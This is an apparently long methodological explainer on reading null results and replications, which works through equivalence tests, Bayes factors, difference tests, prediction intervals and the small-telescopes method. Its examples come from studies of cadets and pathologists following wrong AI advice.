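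Suppose 1,000 radiologists each see four scans with wrong advice from a program, and the share who follow it is 5% on the first scan, 10% on the second, 15% on the third and 50% on the fourth. The average is 20%, and with so many radiologists, its standard error for these four scans is under one percentage point. But as an estimate of how often radiologists follow wrong advice on scans in general, the average is based on only four observations, and its standard error is about 10 points. Recruiting more radiologists would not help, because this error comes from the differences between scans. A replication with four new scans could easily find 10% because none of them was as misleading as the fourth scan here.

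*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) shows that analyses which ignore variation between stimuli can be substantially biased. It recommends a mixed model, a regression that treats both the participants and the stimuli as samples. In simulations with moderate variation between stimuli, Westfall and colleagues found that such a model reduced standardised effects by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Adding participants without adding stimuli therefore makes the simpler analyses overstate effects more. Ordinary power calculations also ignore variation between stimuli, and *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* offers replacements that take both samples into account.

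How much the images add to the uncertainty of a result depends on the comparison. If every image appears equally often with machine-labelled and human-labelled advice, an unusually hard image raises both switching rates and doesn't change the estimated source effect. The images then add uncertainty only if the source effect varies between them. When a study compares easy with hard images, each image is in only one group, so any variation in switching rates between images within a group adds uncertainty.

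A replication that reuses the original images removes one possible explanation for a null result, but any oddity in those images carries over. Wording can be a stimulus too. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that using too few stimuli can threaten construct validity, which is whether an experiment measures what it is meant to measure. The aircraft task describes its machine adviser only as an "AI algorithm". A source effect found with that phrase may be a reaction to the word "algorithm", and an experiment that uses only one phrase cannot rule that out.

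### Rare errors

The cadets followed wrong AI advice 20 times in 516 trials. When errors are this rare, precision depends almost entirely on how many there are. Suppose a researcher split the trials in half, for example by the cadets' knowledge of AI. The errors would have to divide at least 15 to 5, a threefold difference in error rates, for the difference to be significant, and a split of 14 to 6 would not be enough (own calculation). Even this threshold assumes that each error came from a different cadet.

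A low rate also leaves little room for improvement, a problem known as a floor effect. If a training course halves an error rate of 4%, the rate falls by only two percentage points. The number of independent trials needed in each condition is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 sets the usual threshold for significance and 0.84 sets power at 80%. For a fall from 4% to 2%, this comes to about 1,140 trials per condition. A fall from 40% to 20%, also a halving, would need only about 80 (own calculation).

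With 2.2 eligible trials per cadet, an experiment that put different cadets in each condition would need about 1,040 cadets in total, more than four times as many as took part. If ρ is 0.3, it would need about 1,400. Counting only the trials with wrong advice would double the error rate but halve the number of trials per cadet, so the number of cadets needed would stay about the same.

### Nineteen errors against nineteen

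Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, had the same difficulty with medical professionals. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI program's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. They counted an automation bias error when an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong one from the program.

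There were 38 such errors in 560 estimates with AI help, or 7%. Of these, 19 occurred in the 280 estimates made under time pressure and 19 in the 280 made without it. The team had predicted that time pressure would increase these errors, and acknowledged that there may have been too few to reveal an effect. If the estimates were independent, an experiment of this size would detect a rise from 7% to 10% only about one time in four, but would detect a doubling to 14% nearly four times in five (own calculation).

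The number of images may limit the data even more. An error could occur only where the program's estimate fell on the wrong side of 25%, and the program was highly accurate on about half of the images. The 38 errors could therefore come from just a few images. Some of the errors may also have nothing to do with the AI, because an expert who said 24% one week might say 27% two weeks later without any advice.

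Rosbach and colleagues also concluded that time pressure made the errors more severe. Estimates in the error cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. But this comparison rests on the same two sets of 19 errors, and the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6.2 points (own calculation from the published spreads), so it is not distinguishable from zero.

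A later paper, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), again reports no effect of time pressure on the frequency of automation bias. It has the same 28 experts, 560 estimates and 38 errors as the earlier paper and describes itself as an extended analysis of that experiment, so a tally of null results should count the two papers once rather than treat the second as a replication.

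The extended analysis measured reliance on a scale from 0 for ignoring the program's estimate to 1 for adopting it. The experts averaged 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a significant difference (p = 0.017). Nearly every estimate contributes to this measure, but only 38 contribute to the error count. The experiment could therefore detect an effect of time pressure on reliance but had little chance of detecting a modest effect on errors.

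The mixed models in the 2026 paper treat the experts, but not the images, as a sample. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, argue that mixed models generalise best when they include every source of random variation that the design allows. The pathology results may therefore be less certain for new images than their p-values indicate.

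### Getting a standard error from percentages

Many papers report percentages without standard errors, but a reader can often calculate the standard error from other figures. Dividing the width of a 95% confidence interval by 3.92 gives the standard error, as does dividing the difference by its test statistic (or by the square root of the statistic, for a chi-square comparing two groups). An exact p-value can be converted into a test statistic, but "p < 0.001" only sets an upper limit on the standard error.

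Adjusted figures need more care. Kahn and colleagues give predicted error rates of 8.3% for cadets (interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%). Treating the two intervals as independent gives a standard error of about 2.5 points for the gap, while their linear regression gives 3.9. The regression's figure is the one to use, because both predictions come from one model and their errors are linked.

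If a paper gives only percentages, the reader needs the number of trials behind each. For the cadets' source effect, Kahn and colleagues report switching rates of 6.5% with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, but no test statistic. Their tables show that each kind of advice came with 44% of the 2,360 trials, or about 1,040. The formula for a difference between two proportions then gives a standard error of 1.1 points. Because every cadet could receive both kinds of advice, the standard error needs inflating for clustering only if the source effect varies between cadets. The rates are in doubt, because the paper's tables imply switching about twice as often as its text does. Doubling both rates would make the difference 0.8 points instead of 0.4, and its standard error about 1.5 (own calculation).

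For a comparison between groups, the last step is to multiply the standard error by the square root of the design effect. The raw gap between cadets and civilians in following wrong AI advice, 3.9% against 9.0%, has a standard error of 1.1 points if trials are independent and about 1.4 points if ρ is 0.3. When ρ is unknown, a cautious reader can use the number of people in the formula instead of the number of trials, which here gives 1.7 points. A conclusion that holds with this larger standard error does not depend on a guess about how alike one person's answers are.

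## Work out which effect sizes the null result excludes

A reader can use an estimate and its standard error to tell which effect sizes the data make implausible and which remain possible. A null result always leaves zero possible, so its value depends on which other effect sizes it excludes. If a large effect also remains possible, the result settles very little.

The worked examples here are two null results from Kahn and colleagues. First, cadets and young civilians showed similar algorithm aversion. Second, the testing label had no significant effect among the 702 young civilians, although it had a clear effect in the full nine-country sample.

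### Absence of evidence

Statisticians often cite the title of a 1995 paper by Douglas Altman and Martin Bland, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". A high p-value means the data are unsurprising if the effect is zero, but they may be just as unsurprising if it is five points.

Researchers often misreport non-significant results as showing no effect. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, cites evidence that about half of scientific papers make this mistake. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, describe it as common in clinical research, where showing that treatments do not differ can matter as much as showing that they do.

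*Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* (Schmidt, 2025) gives an example from a trial of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. In one subgroup, the rate of intracranial or fatal bleeding on the drug was 0.86 times the rate on placebo (p = 0.71). The investigators concluded that there was no increase in such bleeding. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.40 to 1.87, so the data were compatible with anything from a 60% reduction to an 87% increase.

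*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* describes the one setting in which a non-significant result justifies acting as if an effect were absent. Researchers must define the alternative hypothesis explicitly and run a study with enough power to detect it. Suppose a study has 95% power to detect a source effect of five points. If researchers act as if no effect of that size exists whenever such a study gives a non-significant result, they will be wrong in only 5% of the cases where the effect does exist. This rule limits errors over many studies, but it does not measure the evidence in any one of them.

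### Power calculated from the observed effect

After a null result, researchers often calculate observed power, which is the power the study would have had if the true effect were exactly equal to the estimate. They take low observed power as a sign that the study was too small, and high observed power as a sign that the effect is absent. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that observed power cannot do this job because it only restates the p-value. For a one-sided test of a normally distributed estimate, the two quantities are

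p-value = 1 − Φ(z)

observed power = 1 − Φ(z_α − z),

where z is the estimate divided by its standard error, z_α is the value of z needed for significance (1.645 at the 5% level), and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Both formulas depend on the data only through z, so anyone who knows the p-value can work out the observed power. A result exactly on the threshold has an observed power of 50%, and every non-significant result has less. The combination that would supposedly support the null hypothesis, high observed power with a non-significant result, therefore cannot occur in this test.

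Observed power can make a study look too small, as the aversion result shows. The gap between civilians (45.1%) and cadets (44.4%) was 0.7 percentage points. If the trials are independent, the standard error is 2.5 points, and the observed power is only 6% because the estimate is so close to zero. With that standard error, the study had a 51% chance of detecting a true gap of five points and a 98% chance of detecting one of ten (own calculation).

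Schmidt makes the same point with two ratios that share a p-value of 0.71 and an observed power of 7%. One is 0.86, with an interval from 0.39 to 1.91. The other is 1.00, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.01. The wide interval leaves large harms and large benefits possible, while the narrow one rules out all but trivial differences.

Hoenig and Heisey also object to treating high power to detect a practically important effect as evidence against that effect. In their example, the estimate is 2 with a standard error of 1.0255, so the result is just short of significance and the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The study would have had a 97% chance of a significant result if the true effect were 4. This doesn't rule out an effect of 4, because the estimate lies exactly halfway between 0 and 4 and the data fit both equally well.

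Power is useful for planning a study and for judging whether a null result should be surprising. After the data are collected, the confidence interval is a better guide to the effect size because it also uses the estimate. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) defends power calculations based on observed effects in general, but agrees that they are often uninformative for a single test.

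### The confidence interval

The simplest way to read a null result is to look at both ends of its confidence interval. Assuming independent trials, the 95% interval for the aversion gap runs from −4.2 to 5.7 points, where a positive number means civilians were more averse than cadets (own calculation). Kahn and colleagues had predicted a positive gap. Their data are good evidence against a gap of ten points in the measure they used, but a gap of five points remains possible.

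*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends reporting null results by giving the interval and noting whether it includes values of practical importance. For the aversion result, a report might read: "The difference was not significant, and the data are compatible with cadets being up to 5.7 points less averse than civilians or up to 4.2 points more averse."

Values just inside the interval are hardly more plausible than values just outside it. For example, a gap of five points lies inside the 95% interval but outside the 90% interval, which runs from −3.4 to 4.9. Reporting several intervals, or a graph of all of them, avoids giving special weight to one boundary.

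Two people can agree that an interval ends at 5.7 points but disagree about whether that is close enough to zero. Hoenig and Heisey acknowledge that leaving this to judgment can seem unsatisfactory, and they recommend equivalence testing as a formal alternative.

### The equivalence test

In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin, Δ, such that any effect between −Δ and +Δ is too small to matter. The usual test starts from the assumption that there is no effect. An equivalence test instead assumes that the true effect is at least as large as the margin, and the researcher needs evidence to reject that assumption. The method comes from clinical trials, where a cheaper treatment or one with fewer side effects may only need to work about as well as the standard one.

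The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. For an estimate d with standard error SE, their p-values are

p₁ = Φ[(d − Δ)/SE], which tests whether the effect is below +Δ

p₂ = 1 − Φ[(d + Δ)/SE], which tests whether the effect is above −Δ.

The p-value of the equivalence test is the larger of p₁ and p₂, because the effect must be inside both margins. For the aversion gap and a margin of five points, p₁ is Φ[(0.72 − 5)/2.52], or 0.045, and p₂ is 0.012. The larger value is below 0.05, so cadets and civilians count as equivalent at the 5% level.

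Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the margins always gives the same answer as the two one-sided tests. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error in one direction. The true effect cannot be beyond both margins at once, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%.

The aversion gap passes only if each person's answers are independent of one another. The table shows what happens when they are correlated, where ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person (own calculation).

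| Assumption | Standard error | 90% interval | Equivalence p-value, margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trials | 2.5 points | −3.4 to 4.9 | 0.045 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 2.7 points | −3.7 to 5.1 | 0.054 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 2.9 points | −4.1 to 5.6 | 0.073 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 can change whether the result is statistically significant. But the strength of the evidence barely differs between p-values of 0.045 and 0.054, so reporting the p-value is more informative than reporting only whether the result was significant.

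Whether the result passes the equivalence test also depends on which trials are counted. Counting only the estimated number of trials with correct advice puts aversion at about 90% in both groups. The 90% interval for the gap between them then runs from −2.2 to 5.1 points, so the result fails the test even if the trials are independent (own calculation). An equivalence test also cannot correct for a faulty measure, and the published counts suggest that this measure included people who simply kept a correct answer.

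Critics of equivalence tests focus on the margin, since a researcher who wants to declare an effect absent can choose a wide one. Kahn and colleagues did not set a margin, so the five points used here are only an illustration. That margin would be too wide for judging whether the testing label's effect had reappeared. In the nine-country study, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that effect at 1.7 points for AI advice, with a standard error of 0.4, so the 90% interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.4 points. The whole interval is within five points, so the original positive finding would itself pass an equivalence test with this margin.

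The usual reply is that researchers should set the margin before they see the data and base it on the smallest effect of interest, the smallest effect that would matter for the theory or decision at hand. There are several ways to justify one:

- Halsey describes an invented comparison of heart rates in red deer with a margin of 10 beats per minute, based on the error in estimating the animals' metabolic rate from their heart rate.
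- A trial of the cholesterol drug evolocumab used a margin of 20% of the standard deviation of cognitive scores in the placebo group, according to Schmidt.
- Researchers can also pool earlier studies and set the margin at a fraction of the effect they found.

If no one set a margin in advance, a reader can report the smallest margin that the result would pass, which is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. For the aversion gap, this is 4.9 points if trials are independent and 5.1 points if ρ is 0.1. Readers can then compare this margin with the smallest effect that matters to them.

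### The Bayes factor

A Bayes factor is the number of times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Here, the null hypothesis is that the effect is exactly zero, and the alternative is a range of possible effects. The Bayes factor for the null, written BF₀₁, tells a reader how much to change the odds between them:

odds of the null after the data = odds of the null before the data × BF₀₁.

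A Bayes factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. By convention, 3 is moderate evidence for the null and 10 is strong evidence. Values below 1 favour the alternative.

To calculate a Bayes factor, the researcher has to specify which effects the alternative hypothesis makes plausible and how plausible each one is. This is the prior distribution. A common choice is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation s, which treats small effects as more likely than large ones. The Bayes factor is then

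BF₀₁ = √(1 + s²/SE²) × exp{−½ × [d²/SE² − d²/(SE² + s²)]}.

For the aversion gap, setting s to five points gives a Bayes factor of 2.2. A reader who was 80% confident that cadets and civilians differ should then be about 65% confident. Setting s to 10 points gives a Bayes factor of 3.9. Setting it to 20 points gives 7.7, which would reduce the same reader's confidence from 80% to about 34% (own calculation, assuming independent trials).

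The data are the same in all three cases. A wider prior makes the null look better because it gives more weight to gaps of 20 or 30 points, which would rarely produce an estimate as small as 0.7. Halsey shows this with a simpler measure, the likelihood ratio, which compares zero with one specific alternative. In his invented study of hormone levels in zebra finches, an observed difference of 0.2 on a logarithmic scale is 1.35 times more likely if the true difference is zero than if it is 1, and 11 times more likely than if it is 2.3.

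Critics therefore object that researchers can get the Bayes factor they want by adjusting the prior. As with the margin, the main safeguard is to have people who know the subject choose the prior before seeing the data. Researchers can also show the result for several reasonable priors. In the aversion case, the evidence ranges from weak to moderate depending on the prior, so reporting only one figure would be misleading. Researchers can also base the prior on the original study's result, as replication Bayes factors do.

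Equivalence tests and Bayes factors can give different answers because the Bayes factor described here tests whether an effect is exactly zero, while an equivalence test tests whether it is small enough to ignore. The testing label's effect of 1.7 points in the nine-country study is clearly not zero, but it may be negligible to someone choosing a targeting system. With enough data, a Bayes factor can strongly favour a nonzero effect even when that effect passes an equivalence test.

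### Fifteen null results in cancer research

In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) applied these methods to 15 effects from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, a large effort to repeat published experiments. The original papers had treated all 15 as null results, although two were statistically significant. The project counted a replication as successful if neither the original study nor the replication found a significant effect, and 11 of the 15 pairs met this standard.

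This standard rewards uninformative research, because a team could almost guarantee meeting it by running a tiny replication, which would be very unlikely to find a significant effect. The standard also doesn't limit how often researchers wrongly conclude that a real effect is absent.

Pawel and colleagues compared two pairs that the project had counted as successes. In one, both studies estimated large effects from very small samples, with equivalence p-values of 0.75 and 0.88, so the pair provides almost no evidence about whether the effect exists. In the other, both studies used larger samples and estimated much smaller effects. Their equivalence p-values were 0.06 and 0.04, and their Bayes factors were 5 and 4.1 in favour of the null, which is reasonable evidence that any effect is small.

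When Pawel and colleagues required both studies to pass an equivalence test, only 4 of the 15 pairs succeeded, even with a generous margin of 0.74 standard deviations. Under that margin, converted with a standard formula, a rise in the switching rate from 23% to 53% in the aircraft task would count as negligible (own calculation). When they required a Bayes factor above 3 from both studies, only one pair succeeded. To get back to 11 successes, they would have had to treat effects of more than two standard deviations as negligible, or use a prior with a standard deviation of almost 20.

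The methods disagreed on three effects from one original paper. Pawel and colleagues explain that the original study and the replication were large enough (514 and 1,153 observations) to show that the effects were not exactly zero but small enough to fall within the margin.

These original studies had reported null results, whereas the nine-country study found a positive effect of the testing label. When the original study found an effect, only the replication should have to pass an equivalence test. The counts also cannot show how many failed replications of positive findings are inconclusive. But a reader who treats one non-significant result as a failed replication makes a similar mistake to the cancer project, which treated two non-significant results as a successful replication. Both mistake a lack of evidence for evidence that the effect is absent.

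### The testing label among young civilians

Kahn and colleagues describe the 702 young civilians as relatively insensitive to how well tested the adviser was. The label had an effect of 1.7 points in the full sample, and a reader needs to know how precisely the young civilians' data could measure an effect of that size to judge whether the label affected them less.

The young civilians completed 6,254 trials with advice, divided almost equally between the two testing labels, and switched in 23% of them. The standard error for the difference between the labels is therefore about 1.1 percentage points. If the label affected young civilians as much as everyone else, by 1.7 points, the chance of a significant result was only about 36% (own calculation), so a null result was more likely than not.

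The calculation uses the 23% switching rate from the paper's tables, not the 11.6% in its text, because the 1.7-point effect comes from data with an average rate of 23%. The lower rate would reduce the standard error to 0.8 points and raise the power to about 56%, so a null result would still be unsurprising.

The interval leads to the same conclusion. According to the text, the young civilians switched 0.3 points more often when the source was well tested. Doubling this to match the rates in the tables gives an estimate of 0.6 points and a 95% interval from −1.5 to 2.7. Without the doubling, the interval runs from −1.3 to 1.9. Both intervals include zero and the full sample's 1.7 points.

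An equivalence test could hardly have shown that the effect was absent. With a margin of one point, even an estimate of exactly zero would have failed, because the 90% interval would have extended 1.75 points in each direction. The Bayes factor in favor of no effect depends heavily on the prior. It is 1.7, close to neutral, if the prior's standard deviation is 1.7 points, and 8.1 if it is 10 points (own calculation). The higher value looks like moderate evidence that the label had no effect, but it comes from comparing zero mostly with effects much larger than the one in the full sample. The data are only about 1.5 times as probable if the effect is zero as they are if it is 1.7 points.

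A study would need about 9,600 trials per label, or roughly 2,150 people completing the same task, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1.7 points (own calculation). That sample would be about three times the size of this group.

These power figures assume that the original estimate is accurate. *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017) explains that if journals publish only significant results, the published estimates tend to be too large, and power calculated from them is too high. The problem is worst when the original result was barely significant. It should be minor for the testing label, because the original estimate was about four standard errors above zero. But if the true effect were 1.2 points instead of 1.7, the chance of detecting it among the young civilians would be only about 20%.

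### One failure among several effects

Replications often test several effects at once. Focusing on the one that failed can mislead, because some null results are likely even if every effect is real. If a study has 80% power to detect each of five real effects and the tests are independent, the chance that all five are significant is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance of at least one null result is 67%.

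| Null results among five real effects | Probability with 80% power for each |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| One | 41% |
| Two | 20% |
| Three or more | 6% |

One null result among the five is the most likely outcome, and two would not be unusual. Three or more would be a reason to doubt that all the effects are real or that the study had as much power as planned. With 50% power for each test, the chance of at least one null result rises to 97%.

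Tests on the same participants are usually not fully independent. Inattentive participants, for example, might shrink several effects at once. When results tend to agree, a study is less likely to produce at least one null result but more likely to produce several. If all five tests always agreed, the chance of any null result would be 20%, and all five would then be null.

A reader can also look at all the results together instead of counting how many are significant. If none of the effects exists, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a cluster of low values suggests that at least some are real. Schmidt did this for the rivaroxaban trial. The drug seemed to reduce heart attacks, strokes, amputations and two kinds of blocked blood vessel, but only one reduction was statistically significant. Testing the whole set of p-values gave a combined p-value of 0.02, which suggests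 that the benefit was not limited to that one outcome. Such a test should allow for correlations between the outcomes, because they came from the same patients.

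## Compare the new estimate with the original one

A replication can find no significant effect without contradicting the original study, because both estimates have a margin of error. To find out whether the studies disagree, a reader has to look at the difference between their estimates, but people often compare the p-values instead.

The statistician Andrew Gelman describes this mistake in a blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005). In his example, two experiments give estimated effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first is statistically significant. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it is 1.1 standard errors from zero and could easily be due to chance.

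Gelman later developed the argument in a paper with Hal Stern. They argue that the problem goes beyond 0.05 being an arbitrary threshold. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman shows that two identical experiments could easily give p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Most researchers would call the first strong evidence and ignore the second.

### One original study and two replications

Suppose an experiment finds that people follow wrong advice 10 percentage points more often when it is labelled as coming from a machine rather than a person. Two other teams repeat the experiment. All the numbers in this example are invented.

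| Study | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 points | 4 | 2.2 to 17.8 | 0.01 |
| Replication A | 3 points | 4 | −4.8 to 10.8 | 0.45 |
| Replication B | 1 point | 2 | −2.9 to 4.9 | 0.62 |

Replication A is the same size as the original. Replication B is about four times as large, so its standard error is about half as large. Both results are null, but they differ greatly in how strongly they count against the original finding.

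### The difference test

The difference test divides the gap between two estimates by the standard error of that gap:

z = (d_o − d_r) / √(SE_o² + SE_r²),

where d is an estimate, SE is its standard error, and the letters o and r stand for the original and the replication. For replication A, z is 7/5.66, or 1.24, with a p-value of 0.22. For replication B, it is 9/4.47, or 2.01, with a p-value of 0.04. So replication B differs significantly from the original, though only just, and replication A does not.

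Lakens's textbook chapter *Replication Studies* calls this test the most straightforward way to analyse a replication and also the least common. One reason researchers avoid it is that it has low power when the original study was small. If the true effect were 10 points in the original setting and zero in the new one, the test would detect the difference 42% of the time with a replication the size of A and 61% with one the size of B. Even an infinitely large replication would raise this only to 71%, because the original's standard error would stay the same (own calculation).

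A non-significant difference is therefore weak evidence that two studies agree. The 95% interval for the gap between the original and replication A runs from −4 to 18 points, so the true effects could be identical or 18 points apart. Showing that they are similar would take an equivalence test on the gap. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025) describes a "correspondence test" that combines a difference test with an equivalence test and can return an indeterminate result. With a margin of five points, the result for replication A would be indeterminate.

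The testing label in the West Point paper had a significant effect on cadets but not on young civilians, and the difference test helps here too. The paper's text gives effects of 3.9 points for cadets and 0.3 for young civilians. The difference of 3.6 points has a standard error of about 1.35, so z is about 2.7. Doubling the rates to match the paper's tables raises z to about 4 (own calculation, assuming independent trials). The cadets probably responded more strongly than the young civilians.

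With the rates that match the tables, young civilians differ from the rest of the nine-country sample by only about one standard error (own calculation). The comparison is with the rest of the sample, rather than all of it, because the formula requires two groups that don't overlap.

### The prediction interval

A prediction interval shows the same comparison as a range. It gives the estimates to expect from a replication of a certain size if the true effect is the same in both studies, so that the results differ only by chance. The 95% version is

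d_o ± 1.96 × √(SE_o² + SE_r²).

For a study the size of replication A, the 95% prediction interval runs from −1.1 to 21.1 points, which includes A's estimate of 3. For a study the size of replication B, it runs from 1.2 to 18.8 points, which just excludes B's estimate of 1. This method always agrees with a test of the difference between the two estimates because, as *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* points out, an estimate outside the 95% prediction interval differs from the original at the 5% level.

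Pawel and colleagues note that statisticians usually recommend the prediction interval or an equivalent test because these account for the uncertainty in both studies. Checking whether the replication's confidence interval contains the original estimate treats that estimate as exactly right. If the true effect were the same in both studies, a replication the size of A would still fail this check 17% of the time, and one the size of B would fail it 38% of the time (own calculation). More precise replications would wrongly contradict the original more often.

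The choice of method can change how many of a field's replications appear successful. In 2015, a large team published replications of 100 psychology studies, and news reports focused on the finding that only 36% had replicated, meaning that the new result was significant. Patil, Peng and Leek (2016), in *What should we expect when we replicate*, reanalysed the data and found that 77% of the replication estimates fell inside the 95% prediction interval.

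The higher figure doesn't mean that 77% of the effects are real, because a small original study has a wide prediction interval, which can include zero. In the invented example, replication A could have estimated an effect of exactly zero and still been consistent with the original. If a replication is the same size as the original study, the interval excludes zero only if the original p-value was below about 0.006 (own calculation). *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* calls it somewhat ironic that more uncertain original findings are harder for a replication to disconfirm. *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science* (2015), a blog post about the psychology reanalysis, acknowledges that many of the studies were so small that it is hard to separate real failures from expected variation.

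Researchers also disagree about how much reassurance to take from such intervals. In *Prediction Interval*, Spence and Stanley (2016) offer them for checking whether chance alone could explain a difference. They have argued in a series of articles that a single failed replication may be less serious than people assume. *Realistic Expectations for Replications* accepts that prediction intervals are well established, but objects that Spence and Stanley's broader claims rest on another method, used in their early work, that is far too pessimistic.

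### The small telescopes test

Uri Simonsohn proposed another method in *Small telescopes* (2015) because the difference test works poorly when the original study was small. His method tests whether the true effect is too small for the original study to have had a reasonable chance of detecting it. The name compares a study to a telescope. If an astronomer reports a new planet, and a better telescope shows that any planet there would be too faint for the first telescope to detect, the original sighting is no longer good evidence of a planet, though there could still be one.

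By convention, the benchmark is the effect that the original study had 33% power to detect. A study with a standard error of 4 points has 33% power when the true effect is about 1.52 standard errors, or 6.1 points. The analyst then runs a one-sided test of whether the effect is smaller than this benchmark, using only the replication's data:

- Replication A gives z = (3 − 6.1)/4 = −0.77 and a p-value of 0.22, so it cannot rule out an effect of 6.1 points.
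- Replication B gives z = (1 − 6.1)/2 = −2.54 and a p-value of 0.006, so it rules out an effect that large.

Under this method, replication A is uninformative and only replication B counts as a failure to replicate. Even if the true effect were zero, a study the size of A would rule out an effect of 6.1 points only 45% of the time, compared with 92% for a study the size of B (own calculation). To avoid this problem, Simonsohn (2013), in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, recommends using 2.5 times the original sample, which gives the test 80% power.

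Lakens objects that the 33% benchmark is completely arbitrary. In this example, the choice hardly matters. Replication B would still pass with a benchmark of 20% power (4.5 points), and replication A would still be inconclusive with a benchmark of 50% (7.8 points).

More awkwardly, the benchmark makes smaller original studies easier to reject. Suppose the original had estimated 20 points with a standard error of 8. Its p-value would still be 0.01, but the benchmark would double to 12.2 points, and replication A would now count as a failure to replicate. In the difference test, however, a larger standard error makes the original harder to contradict, and replication A would not differ significantly from it even though the estimates are 17 points apart.

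Lakens prefers to test against the smallest effect of interest. In one case, the original researchers helped set it. They had reported that people respond faster when the movement they must make matches the one described in a sentence. Before a replication by many laboratories, they said they would consider an effect of 50 milliseconds or less theoretically negligible. The replication was large enough to rule out a larger effect.

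### The replication Bayes factor

*Bayesian tests to quantify the result of a replication attempt* (Verhagen and Wagenmakers, 2014) proposes a Bayes factor that takes its prior from the original study. This replication Bayes factor compares how well the new data fit the hypothesis that the effect is exactly zero with how well they fit the hypothesis that it is about as large as the original study indicated. The simplest version represents the second hypothesis as a normal distribution centred on the original estimate, with the original standard error as its standard deviation.

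*Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* (2022) gives the formula, in which values above 1 favour no effect:

BF = √(1 + SE_o²/SE_r²) × exp{−½ × [d_r²/SE_r² − (d_r − d_o)²/(SE_o² + SE_r²)]}.

This comes to 1.41 × 1.62, or 2.3, for replication A and 2.24 × 6.69, or 15, for replication B. The absence of an effect therefore predicts the data from A only slightly better than the effect does, but it predicts the data from B much better. A reader who is 80% confident in the effect after reading the original study should be about 64% confident after also reading replication A, or about 21% confident after reading replication B instead.

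The Bayes factor of 15 is evidence against an effect close to the original estimate, but it is much weaker evidence about small effects, because the alternative hypothesis assigns only a 2% probability to effects below 2 points. B's estimate of 1 point is equally far from zero and from 2 points, so its data fit a true effect of 2 points as well as they fit no effect.

*Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating* (Ly, Etz and colleagues, 2018) describes the factor as the evidence from the replication given the data already acquired from the original. The figure of 15 therefore leaves out the original's own evidence, which a reader who hadn't yet taken it into account would need to include. With a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, the original study alone favours an effect by 5.5 to 1. Adding replication B changes this to odds of 1.7 to 1 for no effect (own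 calculation). Together, the two studies provide little evidence about whether an effect exists.

The replication factor also puts no limit on how much a strong replication can make up for a weak original study. *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (2020) proposes a stricter measure for researchers who want to count a finding as replicated only if both studies are convincing.

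### Pooling the two results

If two studies estimate the same effect, combining them gives the most precise estimate. The usual method weights each estimate by 1/SE², so more precise studies count for more. Replication A has the same weight as the original, and pooling the two gives an estimate of 6.5 points with a standard error of 2.8. This estimate is 2.3 standard errors above zero, which is significant. Replication B has four times the original's weight, and pooling it with the original gives an estimate of 2.8 points with a standard error of 1.8, which is not significant.

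The combined evidence still favours the effect even though replication A failed. Its estimate of three points is positive, and the original estimate was far enough from zero that the average of the two is still significant.

The bigger problem is that pooling treats both estimates as unbiased. If the original was published because it was significant, its estimate is probably too high, and Lakens warns that the pooled estimate will be too high as well. If the true effect were zero and journals published only significant positive results, pooling a published original with a replication of the same size would give a significant estimate about one time in three (own calculation). A reader who suspects this kind of selection should give the replication more weight than its standard error alone would justify.

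### When the methods conflict

The methods seem to give different verdicts because they test different things.

| Method | What it tests | Replication A | Replication B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance of the replication | Whether the new data alone show an effect | No | No |
| Difference test or prediction interval | Whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain | No (p = 0.22) | Yes (p = 0.04) |
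| Small telescopes | Whether the effect is too small for the original study to have detected reliably | Unclear (p = 0.22) | Yes (p = 0.006) |
| Replication Bayes factor | Whether no effect predicts the new data better than the original estimate does | Slightly (2.3) | Strongly (15) |
| Pooled estimate | How large the effect is if both studies are unbiased | 6.5 points (1.0 to 12.0) | 2.8 points (−0.7 to 6.3) |

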